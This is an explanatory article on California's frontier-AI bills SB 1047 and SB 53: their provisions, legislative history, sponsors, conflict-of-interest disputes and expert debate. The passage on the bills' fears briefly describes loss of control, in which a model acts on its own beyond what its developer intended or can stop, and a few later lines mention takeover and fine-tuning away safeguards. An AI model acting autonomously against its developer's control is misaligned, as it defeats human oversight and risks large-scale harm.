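# How AI safety supporters divided over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

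## What did SB 1047 propose, and what became of the two bills?

SB 1047 and SB 53 were California bills to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Other states had already passed laws on privacy, chatbots that pose as people, and discriminatory algorithms, but Kohler (2024) judged in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that no other state effort had stirred as much controversy as SB 1047. The bill dealt with how a company builds an AI system, while most of those laws deal with what a system puts out.

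The bills also divided AI safety supporters, the people and groups who see catastrophe from advanced AI as a serious possibility and want action to reduce the risk. Some backed SB 1047, some thought it too burdensome or poorly targeted, some thought it too weak, and one important company offered support only if the legislature amended it.

### Frontier models and two fears

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train such a model by adjusting a huge set of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. The amount of arithmetic this takes, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. It is useful to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training, when the model's abilities can't yet be measured.

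Two fears lay behind the bills. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The second was loss of control, in which a model acts on its own in ways that its developer did not intend and perhaps cannot stop. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction".

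SB 1047 turned these fears into a list of disasters that it called critical harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be criminal in a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

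A model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable one of these harms and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. So a model that only repeated information found in any library would not have met this definition.

None of these disasters had happened, so everyone had to argue from limited evidence. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that precautions based on limited evidence may turn out useless or unnecessary, but that a government that waits for better evidence may act too late.

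### The bill that left the Senate

The Senate, California's upper house, passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the amended text of 5 June, contains both the wording the Senate passed and the first round of Assembly changes.

The duties applied to "covered models". In the Senate's version, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Kohler notes that the drafters adapted this figure from President Biden's executive order on AI. A model was also covered if it was trained with enough compute to perform about as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. Because training methods improve, a given level of performance takes less compute each year, so this second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

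The June amendment replaced the performance test with a cost test. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Senators voted on the bill in May, before the $100 million threshold was added, though accounts of the bill often describe it as part of the original design. The change reassured small companies, but it also meant that a developer who built an equally dangerous model for $60 million would have no obligations under the bill.

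The bill would have had each developer write its own safety plan rather than apply for a license. The developer would have sent a copy to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division in the California Department of Technology, and certified its compliance under penalty of perjury. The state Attorney General could have sued developers that fell short. The division would have reviewed the certifications, issued guidance and standards, accredited outside auditors, published anonymized reports of safety incidents and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Fees from developers would have paid for this work.

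### One lab and a $150 million training run

If a lab planned to spend $150 million on computing power for a single training run of more than 10^26 operations, the bill would cover its model under either the May or the June test.

SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent computing power to AI labs. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to collect the identity, business purpose and payment details of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut the machines down in an emergency.

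Before training a model, a lab could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the requirements described below, but only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, with a margin for whatever later modifications might add. The straightforward way to qualify was to show that the new model would be no more capable than an existing, plainly harmless one, but companies do not usually spend $150 million to train such a model. The lab would have to certify its reasoning under penalty of perjury, though a good-faith mistake would be excused if the lab reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

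Before the training run begins, a lab that claims no exemption must secure the weights against theft, with protections suited to the risk, including from well-resourced attackers who can combine digital, physical and human means. It must follow applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, as well as industry best practice. It must also be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), analyzing an earlier draft, also called a "kill switch". The Senate's wording covered all copies in the possession of "a person", without making clear whose copies counted. The June text narrowed this to copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, which matters to anyone who publishes weights for others to download.

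The lab also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's central requirement. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" either that the lab would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The lab chose its own tests, but it had to name them and the passing results in advance, and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The tests had to account for the possibility that experts could deliberately retrain a seemingly harmless model to bring out dangerous abilities. The SSP also set out the conditions under which the lab would shut the model down.

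The Senate's version of SB 1047 did not define "reasonable assurance". The June text added that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which ruled out the most alarming reading but left courts to decide how much assurance was enough.

The lab would then have had to put senior staff in charge of its safety and security protocol (SSP), send a copy to the Frontier Model Division and review the SSP every year. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after these steps, the lab could not have started training. This was among the boldest provisions in the bill because it applied to a model that did not yet exist.

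Once training ends, the lab tests the model. Good results could still earn the exemption at this stage. If the results are bad or ambiguous, the lab must put safeguards in place before release, set reasonable requirements for outside developers who build on the model, and make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace any resulting harm to the model and its user. A stopping rule applies here too, and the lab may not release the model while an unreasonable risk remains. The lab makes that judgment itself and does not need state approval to release the model.

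After release, the lab's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, must certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury and describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the SSP is inadequate. The lab has 72 hours to notify the Frontier Model Division if the model's weights are stolen, important security controls fail, or the model does something dangerous that no user asked for. It must also publish a uniform price list for access to the model, a competition rule that has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

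An employee who believes the lab is breaking these rules can report it to the Attorney General, and the lab may not prevent or punish the report. The June text extends this protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks. Because so much of the bill relied on companies assessing themselves, these people might have been the state's best source of information.

Under the June text, the Attorney General could ask a court to fine the lab up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, which for this lab meant up to $15 million and $45 million. (The May formula used the whole development cost except labor, which would usually come to more.) A court could also order the lab to delete the model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fines had no such condition, so the Attorney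 General could seek a fine against a lab with inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. Much of the later argument was about whether to keep this pre-harm enforcement.

The last part of the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research into safe AI and for wider access to computing power, to be created if the legislature later funded it. This part placed no duty on the lab. It gave people a reason to support SB 1047 other than fear of extinction, and brought in allies whom that fear alone might not have. Economic Security California Action (2024), one of three outside organizations that co-sponsored the bill (in California, a co-sponsor helps to develop a bill and campaigns for it), put CalCompute in the headline of its statement on the Senate vote. Its director, Teri Olle, welcomed a future in which big developments in technology serve the public as well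 as a few companies' profits.

### From a statement of intent to a signed law

Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, a bill of intent, which announces a plan but contains no working rules. The Wikipedia article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* treats it as the forerunner of SB 1047, which followed in February 2024. Published vote counts for SB 1047 and SB 53 vary, so the counts below follow the legislature's roll calls and histories. The SB 1047 counts come from LegiScan's *Votes* up to July 2024 and from FastDemocracy's page on the act for August. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* gives the same August figures. The SB 53 counts come from LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

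| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener files SB 294, the bill of intent | |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes SB 1047 | 32–1 |
| 5 June 2024 | Amendment adds the $100 million cost test | |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly privacy committee approves the bill with changes | 8–0 |
| 2 July 2024 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it with changes | 9–1 |
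| August 2024 | Amendments abolish the Frontier Model Division and narrow pre-harm enforcement | |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes SB 1047 | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| 28 May 2025 | Senate passes SB 53 | 37–0 |
| 12 September 2025 | Assembly passes SB 53 | 59–7 |
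| 13 September 2025 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |

SB 1047 changed repeatedly, and people who argued about it often had different versions in mind. The June committee changes alone removed the limited duty exemption, put a five-member board above the Frontier Model Division, allowed the division to revise the compute threshold from 2027 and required outside audits from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection maintained that the amended bill was "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments. The committee was not quite a neutral judge, since it was rewriting the bill itself. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the final version dropped the division and would have required developers to report to the Attorney General instead, with annual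 outside audits starting in 2026.

Both bills passed the legislature, but the governor signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 1047. Their final Senate votes were almost the same, 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53, and both had lost support since first passing the Senate almost unanimously. SB 53 clearly had more support in the Assembly. The legislature never tried to override the veto of SB 1047, which would have required two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

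In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to draw up its own framework, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53, a lighter bill from the same period, was built around safety plans that developers publish.

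### Who stood where

Bengio is a good representative of the bill's backers. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the methods behind modern AI, and he called SB 1047 "a bare minimum for effective regulation".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the position known in California as "support if amended", meaning it did not support the bill as it stood but would if its author made stated changes. After the August amendments, it moved to what Kohler describes as measured support.

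OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the most prominent company to accept that advanced AI carries serious risks and still oppose the bill as too burdensome. Axios reported in *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* that OpenAI said SB 1047 could "stifle innovation". Both companies would have had to obey the law, so both had a stake in the outcome, but some researchers with no model to sell reached similar conclusions.

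The people who found the bill too weak are harder to identify. In a September 2024 overview of the debate, Kohler writes that "some advocates" complained that amendments had watered the bill down, but doesn't name them.

Many other opponents belong to none of these groups because they doubted the bill's premise. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, thought the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers at the expense of demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. Unlike Lofgren, the AI safety supporters agreed with Wiener that the dangers were worth worrying about, but they disagreed about what a state should do.

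## Who sponsored SB 1047, and did a sponsor stand to profit from it?

SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Opponents focused their criticism on the Action Fund. Its president, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. Its sister organization had also received more than $12 million from a funder tied to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and gives much of its attention to the risk of human extinction from AI.

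### The three sponsors

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit known for a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. American tax law restricts lobbying by charities such as CAIS, so in July 2023 its leaders set up the Action Fund as a separate organization whose tax status permits lobbying. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in May 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that they did this partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept coming to CAIS with questions. The Action Fund later co-sponsored Wiener's bill.

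The Action Fund started with two employees and $718,870 of revenue in 2023, according to the tax filing on Intellispect. Its revenue reached $3.58 million in 2024. It paid outside lobbyists $501,237 that year, according to the later filing on Siviq, though some of that may have gone to its work on federal policy. Hendrycks took no salary from it in either year.

Encode Justice was a youth organization with about a thousand members. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July 2024 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Gandhi wanted the state to turn the AI companies' own promises into law. Almost every major lab had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. Gandhi did not want lawmakers to repeat their experience with social media, where companies set the agenda for 20 years.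 Gandhi also said that people had threatened Encode's members and attacked its credibility, but did not say who.

Economic Security California Action cared most about CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favored the bill and drew on anonymous sources who supported it, described the group as an ordinary progressive nonprofit from outside the AI safety movement. According to the blog, someone struck a deal to combine what the group and the safety advocates wanted in one bill, but the author did not know who.

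### Who wrote the bill?

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed SB 1047, wrote that CAIS and Hendrycks had drafted it "in all but name". From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed the bill, reprinted the passage. The technology outlet Pirate Wires had used the same phrase about the Action Fund in July 2024.

Calvin described a more modest role for the sponsors, saying they gave technical advice and suggested language but Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that Wiener had published his bill of intent and then asked the sponsors to put "technical meat on the bones".

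Calvin worked for a sponsor and had reason to stress Wiener's independence, but the hearing of 2 July partly supports that account. Wiener answered most of the detailed questions himself. He told the committee he had turned down proposals for licensing and for strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had taken every precaution. He also said his team had held hundreds of conversations about the subject since early 2023.

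The two accounts can largely be reconciled, because a sponsor can write most of a bill while the legislator decides what stays in it. Pirate Wires produced no drafts or correspondence showing who wrote what, so "in all but name" goes further than its evidence, but the sponsors clearly did much more than lend their names.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks is an AI researcher who designed several standard tests of AI models and a mathematical function used inside ChatGPT. He was one of the two main witnesses for the bill at the July hearing, where he introduced himself as the director of CAIS and said its sister organization was a co-sponsor. He argued that companies' voluntary promises were not reliable enough, and gave the example of Meta disbanding its responsible AI team.

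He did not mention Gray Swan, an AI safety company he had co-founded that had not yet been publicly announced. When reading out the rules, the committee's chair did not ask witnesses to declare financial interests. But Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, listed four companies he had co-founded, three of which were commercializing AI in some form.

Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later, on 16 July, with two products called Shade and Cygnet. Critics alleged a conflict of interest almost immediately, because SB 1047 by then required outside audits of large models. Hendrycks replied the next day that the bill's audits were the kind an accounting firm such as PwC performs. The auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it would do, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits, and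 that as an adviser he took no part in any such work.

On 19 July Pirate Wires published the charge at length. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) argued that Hendrycks could make money from a market he was helping to create, and might even end up setting the standards for judging whether a model was safe. Gorrell had a decent answer to the point about PwC, which was that an auditor of that kind needs data to check and a tool like Shade could collect it, so Gray Swan could sell to the companies under audit without auditing anyone. Gorrell also noticed that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a bigger role than the word "advisor" in his posts implied.

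Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July. It took no position on SB 1047, promised never to become a compliance auditor, and said that its products "are not and will not be designed" to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan appears to have published the value of his stake in the company. The $20 million figure that people often repeat seems to come from Astral Codex Ten, which said after the veto that Hendrycks had given away about that much equity in an AI company. After readers objected, the blog added a correction saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

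### How much of the charge holds up?

Hendrycks shaped the bill. He ran the organization behind a co-sponsor, testified for the bill and defended it in public. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited him with "a big role" in drafting it.

It is less clear that Hendrycks shaped the audit provisions. The March 2024 text called for audits only "as appropriate", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Assembly privacy committee made outside audits mandatory in June, and nothing published so far shows that he asked for them. But the March text already provided for extensive testing and accredited outside certifiers, so the bill would have created some demand for safety services even without the June change.

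Gray Swan could probably have met that demand, and its statement did not really address this. The company ruled out audits, but the testing required of every covered developer was a bigger business opportunity. A company that sells testing tools could expect some business from such a law, whoever does the audits.

The market would have been small, though. When 80,000 Hours summarized the bill in August 2024, no existing model had cost enough to fall under it, so the first customers would have been a few very rich labs that already employed their own testers. The bill did not steer those labs toward any supplier. Gray Swan was also finding customers without SB 1047. Pirate Wires reported that the company had a contract with the British government worth about £129,000, and took this as a sign that it was getting close to regulators. The contract equally shows that a government was willing to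 buy such work before any law required it.

The claim that Hendrycks *meant* to profit has the least evidence behind it. Gorrell asked whether he would benefit but offered no evidence about his motives. Hendrycks led the Action Fund without pay, and he told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and advised it for $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, he said that the job paid $12 a year, again without equity. Some of this rests on his own word, but someone hoping to get rich from AI regulation would be unlikely to keep turning down shares in AI companies.

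A conflict of interest exists whenever someone can influence a decision that may also enrich them, whether or not the money sways them. By that standard Hendrycks had one on 2 July, though it was probably modest. He should have told the legislators who questioned him, because they had no way of knowing about it.

Giving up the stake ended his direct financial interest for the bill's last two months, including the floor votes in August, but the stake had gone unmentioned at the hearing. He also kept advising Gray Swan, which he had helped found, so he still had a reason to want it to do well. That interest is much weaker than owning shares, and it is common among experts who advise legislators.

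### The money from effective altruists

The second charge was about who paid for CAIS. In July 2024, Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a posted list of groups with ties to effective altruism (EA) that supported the bill. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported the remark and named Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, as the main funder of CAIS. By August, From the New World was saying SB 1047 served only "AI Doom’s billionaire donors".

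Opponents usually put Open Philanthropy's support for CAIS at about $10 million, which was too low. The funder's own page, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, lists four grants that add up to roughly $12.5 million:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | A philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
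| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

The timing of Open Philanthropy's grants does not fit a simple story of a donor paying for a law. It made three of the four before Wiener filed the bill of intent that preceded SB 1047. It made the last one to end its support, four months before he introduced SB 1047 itself. All four grants went to CAIS, not to the Action Fund, which did the lobbying.

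But the dates do not rule out that the money helped the campaign. Open Philanthropy intended the exit grant to cover about a year of operations, including nearly all the time SB 1047 was under consideration, and described CAIS's work at that point as including advocacy. General support pays for salaries and offices, which frees other money for other uses. The public copy of the Action Fund's 2024 tax filing omits its donors' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether people from the same movement paid for the lobbyists.

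Ball had a better argument than the one about billionaires. He wrote that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, almost all the groups doing policy work on AI were led by people who feared catastrophe, and effective altruists funded most of them. Legislators turned to these groups because nobody else was offering advice. In Washington, the Senate then held forums with more than 150 participants of many views, and the mood cooled. Sacramento held no comparable forums, so Wiener went on hearing mainly from one side. On this view, the donors didn't need to buy votes because they had already funded people who were ready with answers when politicians started asking questions.

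That is a fair description of how a lot of philanthropy works, and it probably gave the Action Fund a head start. But it does not explain Wiener's involvement very well. By Calvin's account, Wiener took up the subject after talking with people in San Francisco who worried about it, and only then looked for organizations to help. Some of those people were surely effective altruists, but this kind of influence costs very little. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the movement, tells of its author's ex-girlfriend, who was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch on the car ride to the office.

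The head start also did not last. By the July hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, had come out against the bill. Its supporters at the hearing included the service workers' union SEIU and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, neither of which is part of the effective altruism movement.

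### The opponents' investments

Many opponents had much more money at stake than Hendrycks did. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had to obey the law. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, a partner at the firm, as "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors who fought the bill. These interests were no secret, so a legislator who heard from a venture capital firm could discount its views accordingly.

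Fei-Fei Li's position was less obvious. In August 2024 Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", published an opinion piece in *Fortune* against SB 1047, arguing mainly that it would damage open models. Members of Congress cited the piece in a letter opposing the bill. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also cited it and described Li as California's top AI academic.

Li had also founded a startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. According to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither the *Fortune* piece nor the statements from Congress mentioned this. *Fortune* had already reported the investment in May, when Goldman (2024) named Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures among the investors and noted that Li had joined Radical Ventures as a scientific partner the year before. The two firms and New Enterprise Associates led a $230 million funding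 round, according to *Fortune*'s *Fei-Fei Li*. Casado was an early investor in the company, according to *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Li had advised it on AI many times.

Li and Hendrycks each spoke as an independent expert without mentioning a financial tie that the audience would have wanted to know about, and that similarity matters most to a reader or a legislator. Hendrycks helped write the bill, whereas Li only commented on it. Li's tie was on the public record, but nobody outside Gray Swan could easily have found out about Hendrycks's. Hendrycks gave up his shares within ten days of Gray Swan's launch, while Li went on running World Labs.

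SB 1047 also probably would not have applied to World Labs unless the company had trained a model expensive enough to be covered. World Labs' biggest backers had more reason to worry than the company did. The tie does not make Li's argument wrong, just as Gray Swan does not make the case for safety testing wrong. On the day of the veto, Governor Newsom named Li to a new group of advisers on AI policy.

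### What the episode cost the campaign

There is little sign that Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan lost SB 1047 any votes. The Assembly passed the bill comfortably about a month after he agreed to give up the stake. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted Hendrycks in its press release on the floor vote, which it would have been unlikely to do if he had become an embarrassment. Newsom's stated objections to the bill were about other issues.

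The story probably damaged trust somewhat. It gave opponents a concrete example to support their existing suspicion that people who warn about AI have something to sell, and press coverage of Hendrycks's later jobs mentioned it. It seems to have had the opposite effect among supporters. Astral Codex Ten cited the divestment as one reason for his reputation as "incorruptible". SB 53's sponsors were partly different and did not include the Action Fund, but that alone does not show that Gray Swan was the reason.

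## Did researchers worried about AI risk think SB 1047 worth its costs?

Like Hendrycks, most of the best-known scientists who feared a catastrophe from AI thought SB 1047 worth its costs, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies agreed. Readers sympathetic to the bill still found serious faults in the early drafts, and the legislature fixed several of them before the final vote.

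### The scientists' case

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher who shared the Turing Award with him, endorsed the bill together in early August 2024. Like Hendrycks, they did not expect companies to keep voluntary promises, because a company racing to release a stronger model can gain a lot by skimping on precautions. They pointed to Boeing, which regulators had allowed to police itself, with terrible results.

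They also put particular weight on protecting whistleblowers, which would have cost developers little compared with the rest of the bill. Existing law mainly protects employees who report a violation of state law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Someone who thinks a model is dangerous may have no violation to report. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), employees could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply and the employer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

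Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI when he endorsed SB 1047, which the company opposed. OpenAI had never offered him equity or asked him to sign a promise not to criticize it. Aaronson argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill did "remarkably little" considering how fiercely people fought over it. As he read it, the bill would do little more than require safety plans from the biggest developers, protect whistleblowers, and allow lawsuits against careless companies after a disaster, which were presumably possible already.

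On that reading the bill's costs were small, so Aaronson could justify them without assuming enormous benefits. He thought it would help most if the dangers of AI grew gradually, giving governments time to respond step by step as they had with earlier technologies. He conceded that it might seem almost irrelevant to someone who expected a sudden AI takeover.

### The employees' letter

On 9 September 2024, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The signatories included Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, xAI's head of legal Rob Keele, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling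 AI systems smarter than people.

Thirty-seven of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, according to a San Francisco Standard count that Tech.co quoted. Google DeepMind employed 19 of them, OpenAI 15 and Meta three. The rest included former employees, anonymous signatories and people at companies that had not publicly opposed the bill, who risked less by signing.

The letter doesn't show what most people inside the labs thought, because thirty-seven people are a tiny fraction of those three companies' staff and people who sign open letters are not typical of their colleagues. It is better evidence about the burden of complying with the bill. The signatories called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Some of them knew this work firsthand, and they did not think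 it would severely damage their employers.

### OpenAI's opposition and two former employees

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in August 2024. It argued that the bill would hurt innovation and drive developers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. According to *Disappointed but not surprised*, a TechCrunch report, the company argued for federal rules on grounds of national security and competitiveness, and pointed to bills in Congress that it had endorsed.

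The argument for regulating AI at the federal level has some merit. People across the country use models built in California, so one state would in effect have set rules for everyone. If other states then passed different rules, developers would have had to satisfy all of them.

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, answered on 22 August 2024 in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. They wrote that congressional leaders had already said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that a federal law could override California's if Congress changed its mind. The pending federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

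They also called the fear of an exodus "contrived". The bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas. OpenAI had also threatened to leave Europe over the European Union's AI Act, but had stayed. In response to concerns about the bill's burden, they pointed to the promises labs had made at Seoul and similar ones to the White House, and doubted that OpenAI would keep them without a law. They said it had released GPT-4 in India before its own safety procedures allowed.

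OpenAI replied that the two had mischaracterized its position, but they had the stronger argument on whether California should wait for Congress. The final bill said it would not apply where federal law preempted it, so passing SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from acting later. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that California had often stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction", citing data privacy and social media. Aaronson added that nearly everyone would prefer a federal law, but that there was almost no chance of one soon.

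Their accusation of bad faith is harder to prove. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for regulation and then opposed a bill that would have provided some. That looks inconsistent, but a company can sincerely want one national rule and dislike a state one. That explanation would have been easier to believe if a federal bill had been close to passing.

### Faults in the drafts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read the bill closely after the August amendments and concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought some of those amendments clearly improved the bill and others weakened it to satisfy its critics.

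The legislature rewrote the legal standard twice. It first changed the test for the limited duty exemption from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The new test was softer but still unclear. A developer can behave sensibly and still be unable to give much assurance about what strangers will do with its model. The August text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which courts have long experience applying. That standard concerns how the developer behaved, so a disaster alone would not prove a violation.

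After a developer finishes a model, others often fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. The early version of SB 1047 exempted these "derivative" models from most of its requirements, but didn't limit how much extra training they could have. Someone could have trained an existing model for ten times as long and still called the result a derivative. The new developer might have escaped the bill, while the original developer might have had to answer for a much more powerful model that it had no part in building.

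By June the bill set the fine-tuning threshold at 25 percent of the original training compute. The Assembly privacy committee then found another gap. The definition included unmodified copies and did not require a different owner, so a developer could have moved its own model to different machines and claimed the exemption. The committee closed that gap and replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. In August the legislature added a second limit, $10 million in cost. Anyone whose fine-tuning exceeded both limits would take over responsibility for the model.

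This was clearer, but the original developer's job was still very hard. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much fine-tuning. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times fewer, is enough to start changing a model's behavior. The original developer would have had to consider everything from that amount of fine-tuning up to nearly a third of a full training run. The final text required only reasonable care, but this remained the most demanding part of the bill, particularly for developers who publish their weights.

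The August text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the original developer stays responsible for cheaper fine-tuning. This was surely the intention, since a law that ignored cheap fine-tuning would have missed the most likely route to misuse. As Aaronson pointed out, anyone with a model's weights can easily strip out its safeguards.

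The bill's limited duty exemption spared models that their developers judged harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer had to test a model to know that it was harmless but could not train the model until it knew. This was an exaggeration, since a developer without the exemption could still have trained the model under the bill's precautions and claimed the exemption afterward. The privacy committee nevertheless found the exemption confusing, and saw little sense in exempting some large models from a bill premised on large models being risky. It removed the exemption in June.

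Removing the exemption made the bill more expensive, because a lab could no longer have skipped most of the requirements for a new model that was weaker than a harmless one already on the market. The committee accepted that models of 10^26 operations might turn out to be completely harmless, in which case the exemption would have spared their developers a lot of pointless work. A lab could still have argued in its safety and security protocol (SSP) that a weak model needed few safeguards, so the extra cost would have been mostly paperwork and audits. The change stopped labs from excusing themselves by misjudging their own models, but it is not obvious that this was worth the extra cost.

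The legislature left unchanged the $500 million damage threshold for a critical harm, which even some AI safety supporters had reason to question. That threshold is low to someone who mainly fears extinction. A model might be able to do that much damage well before it could threaten humanity, and restricting it in the meantime has drawbacks. But the gap could be short, since a model capable of one $500 million cyberattack might come only slightly before one that doubled a country's ability to attack its enemies.

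Much also depended on how strictly the Attorney General would enforce the bill. A lax one might have accepted weak tests, and a zealous one might have treated any powerful model as an unreasonable risk. Amendments could have removed this problem only by replacing words like "reasonable" with a detailed checklist, which would soon have gone out of date and which companies could have learned to game. So even supporters who had read the bill carefully were partly betting on sensible enforcement.

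### Compliance costs and legal uncertainty

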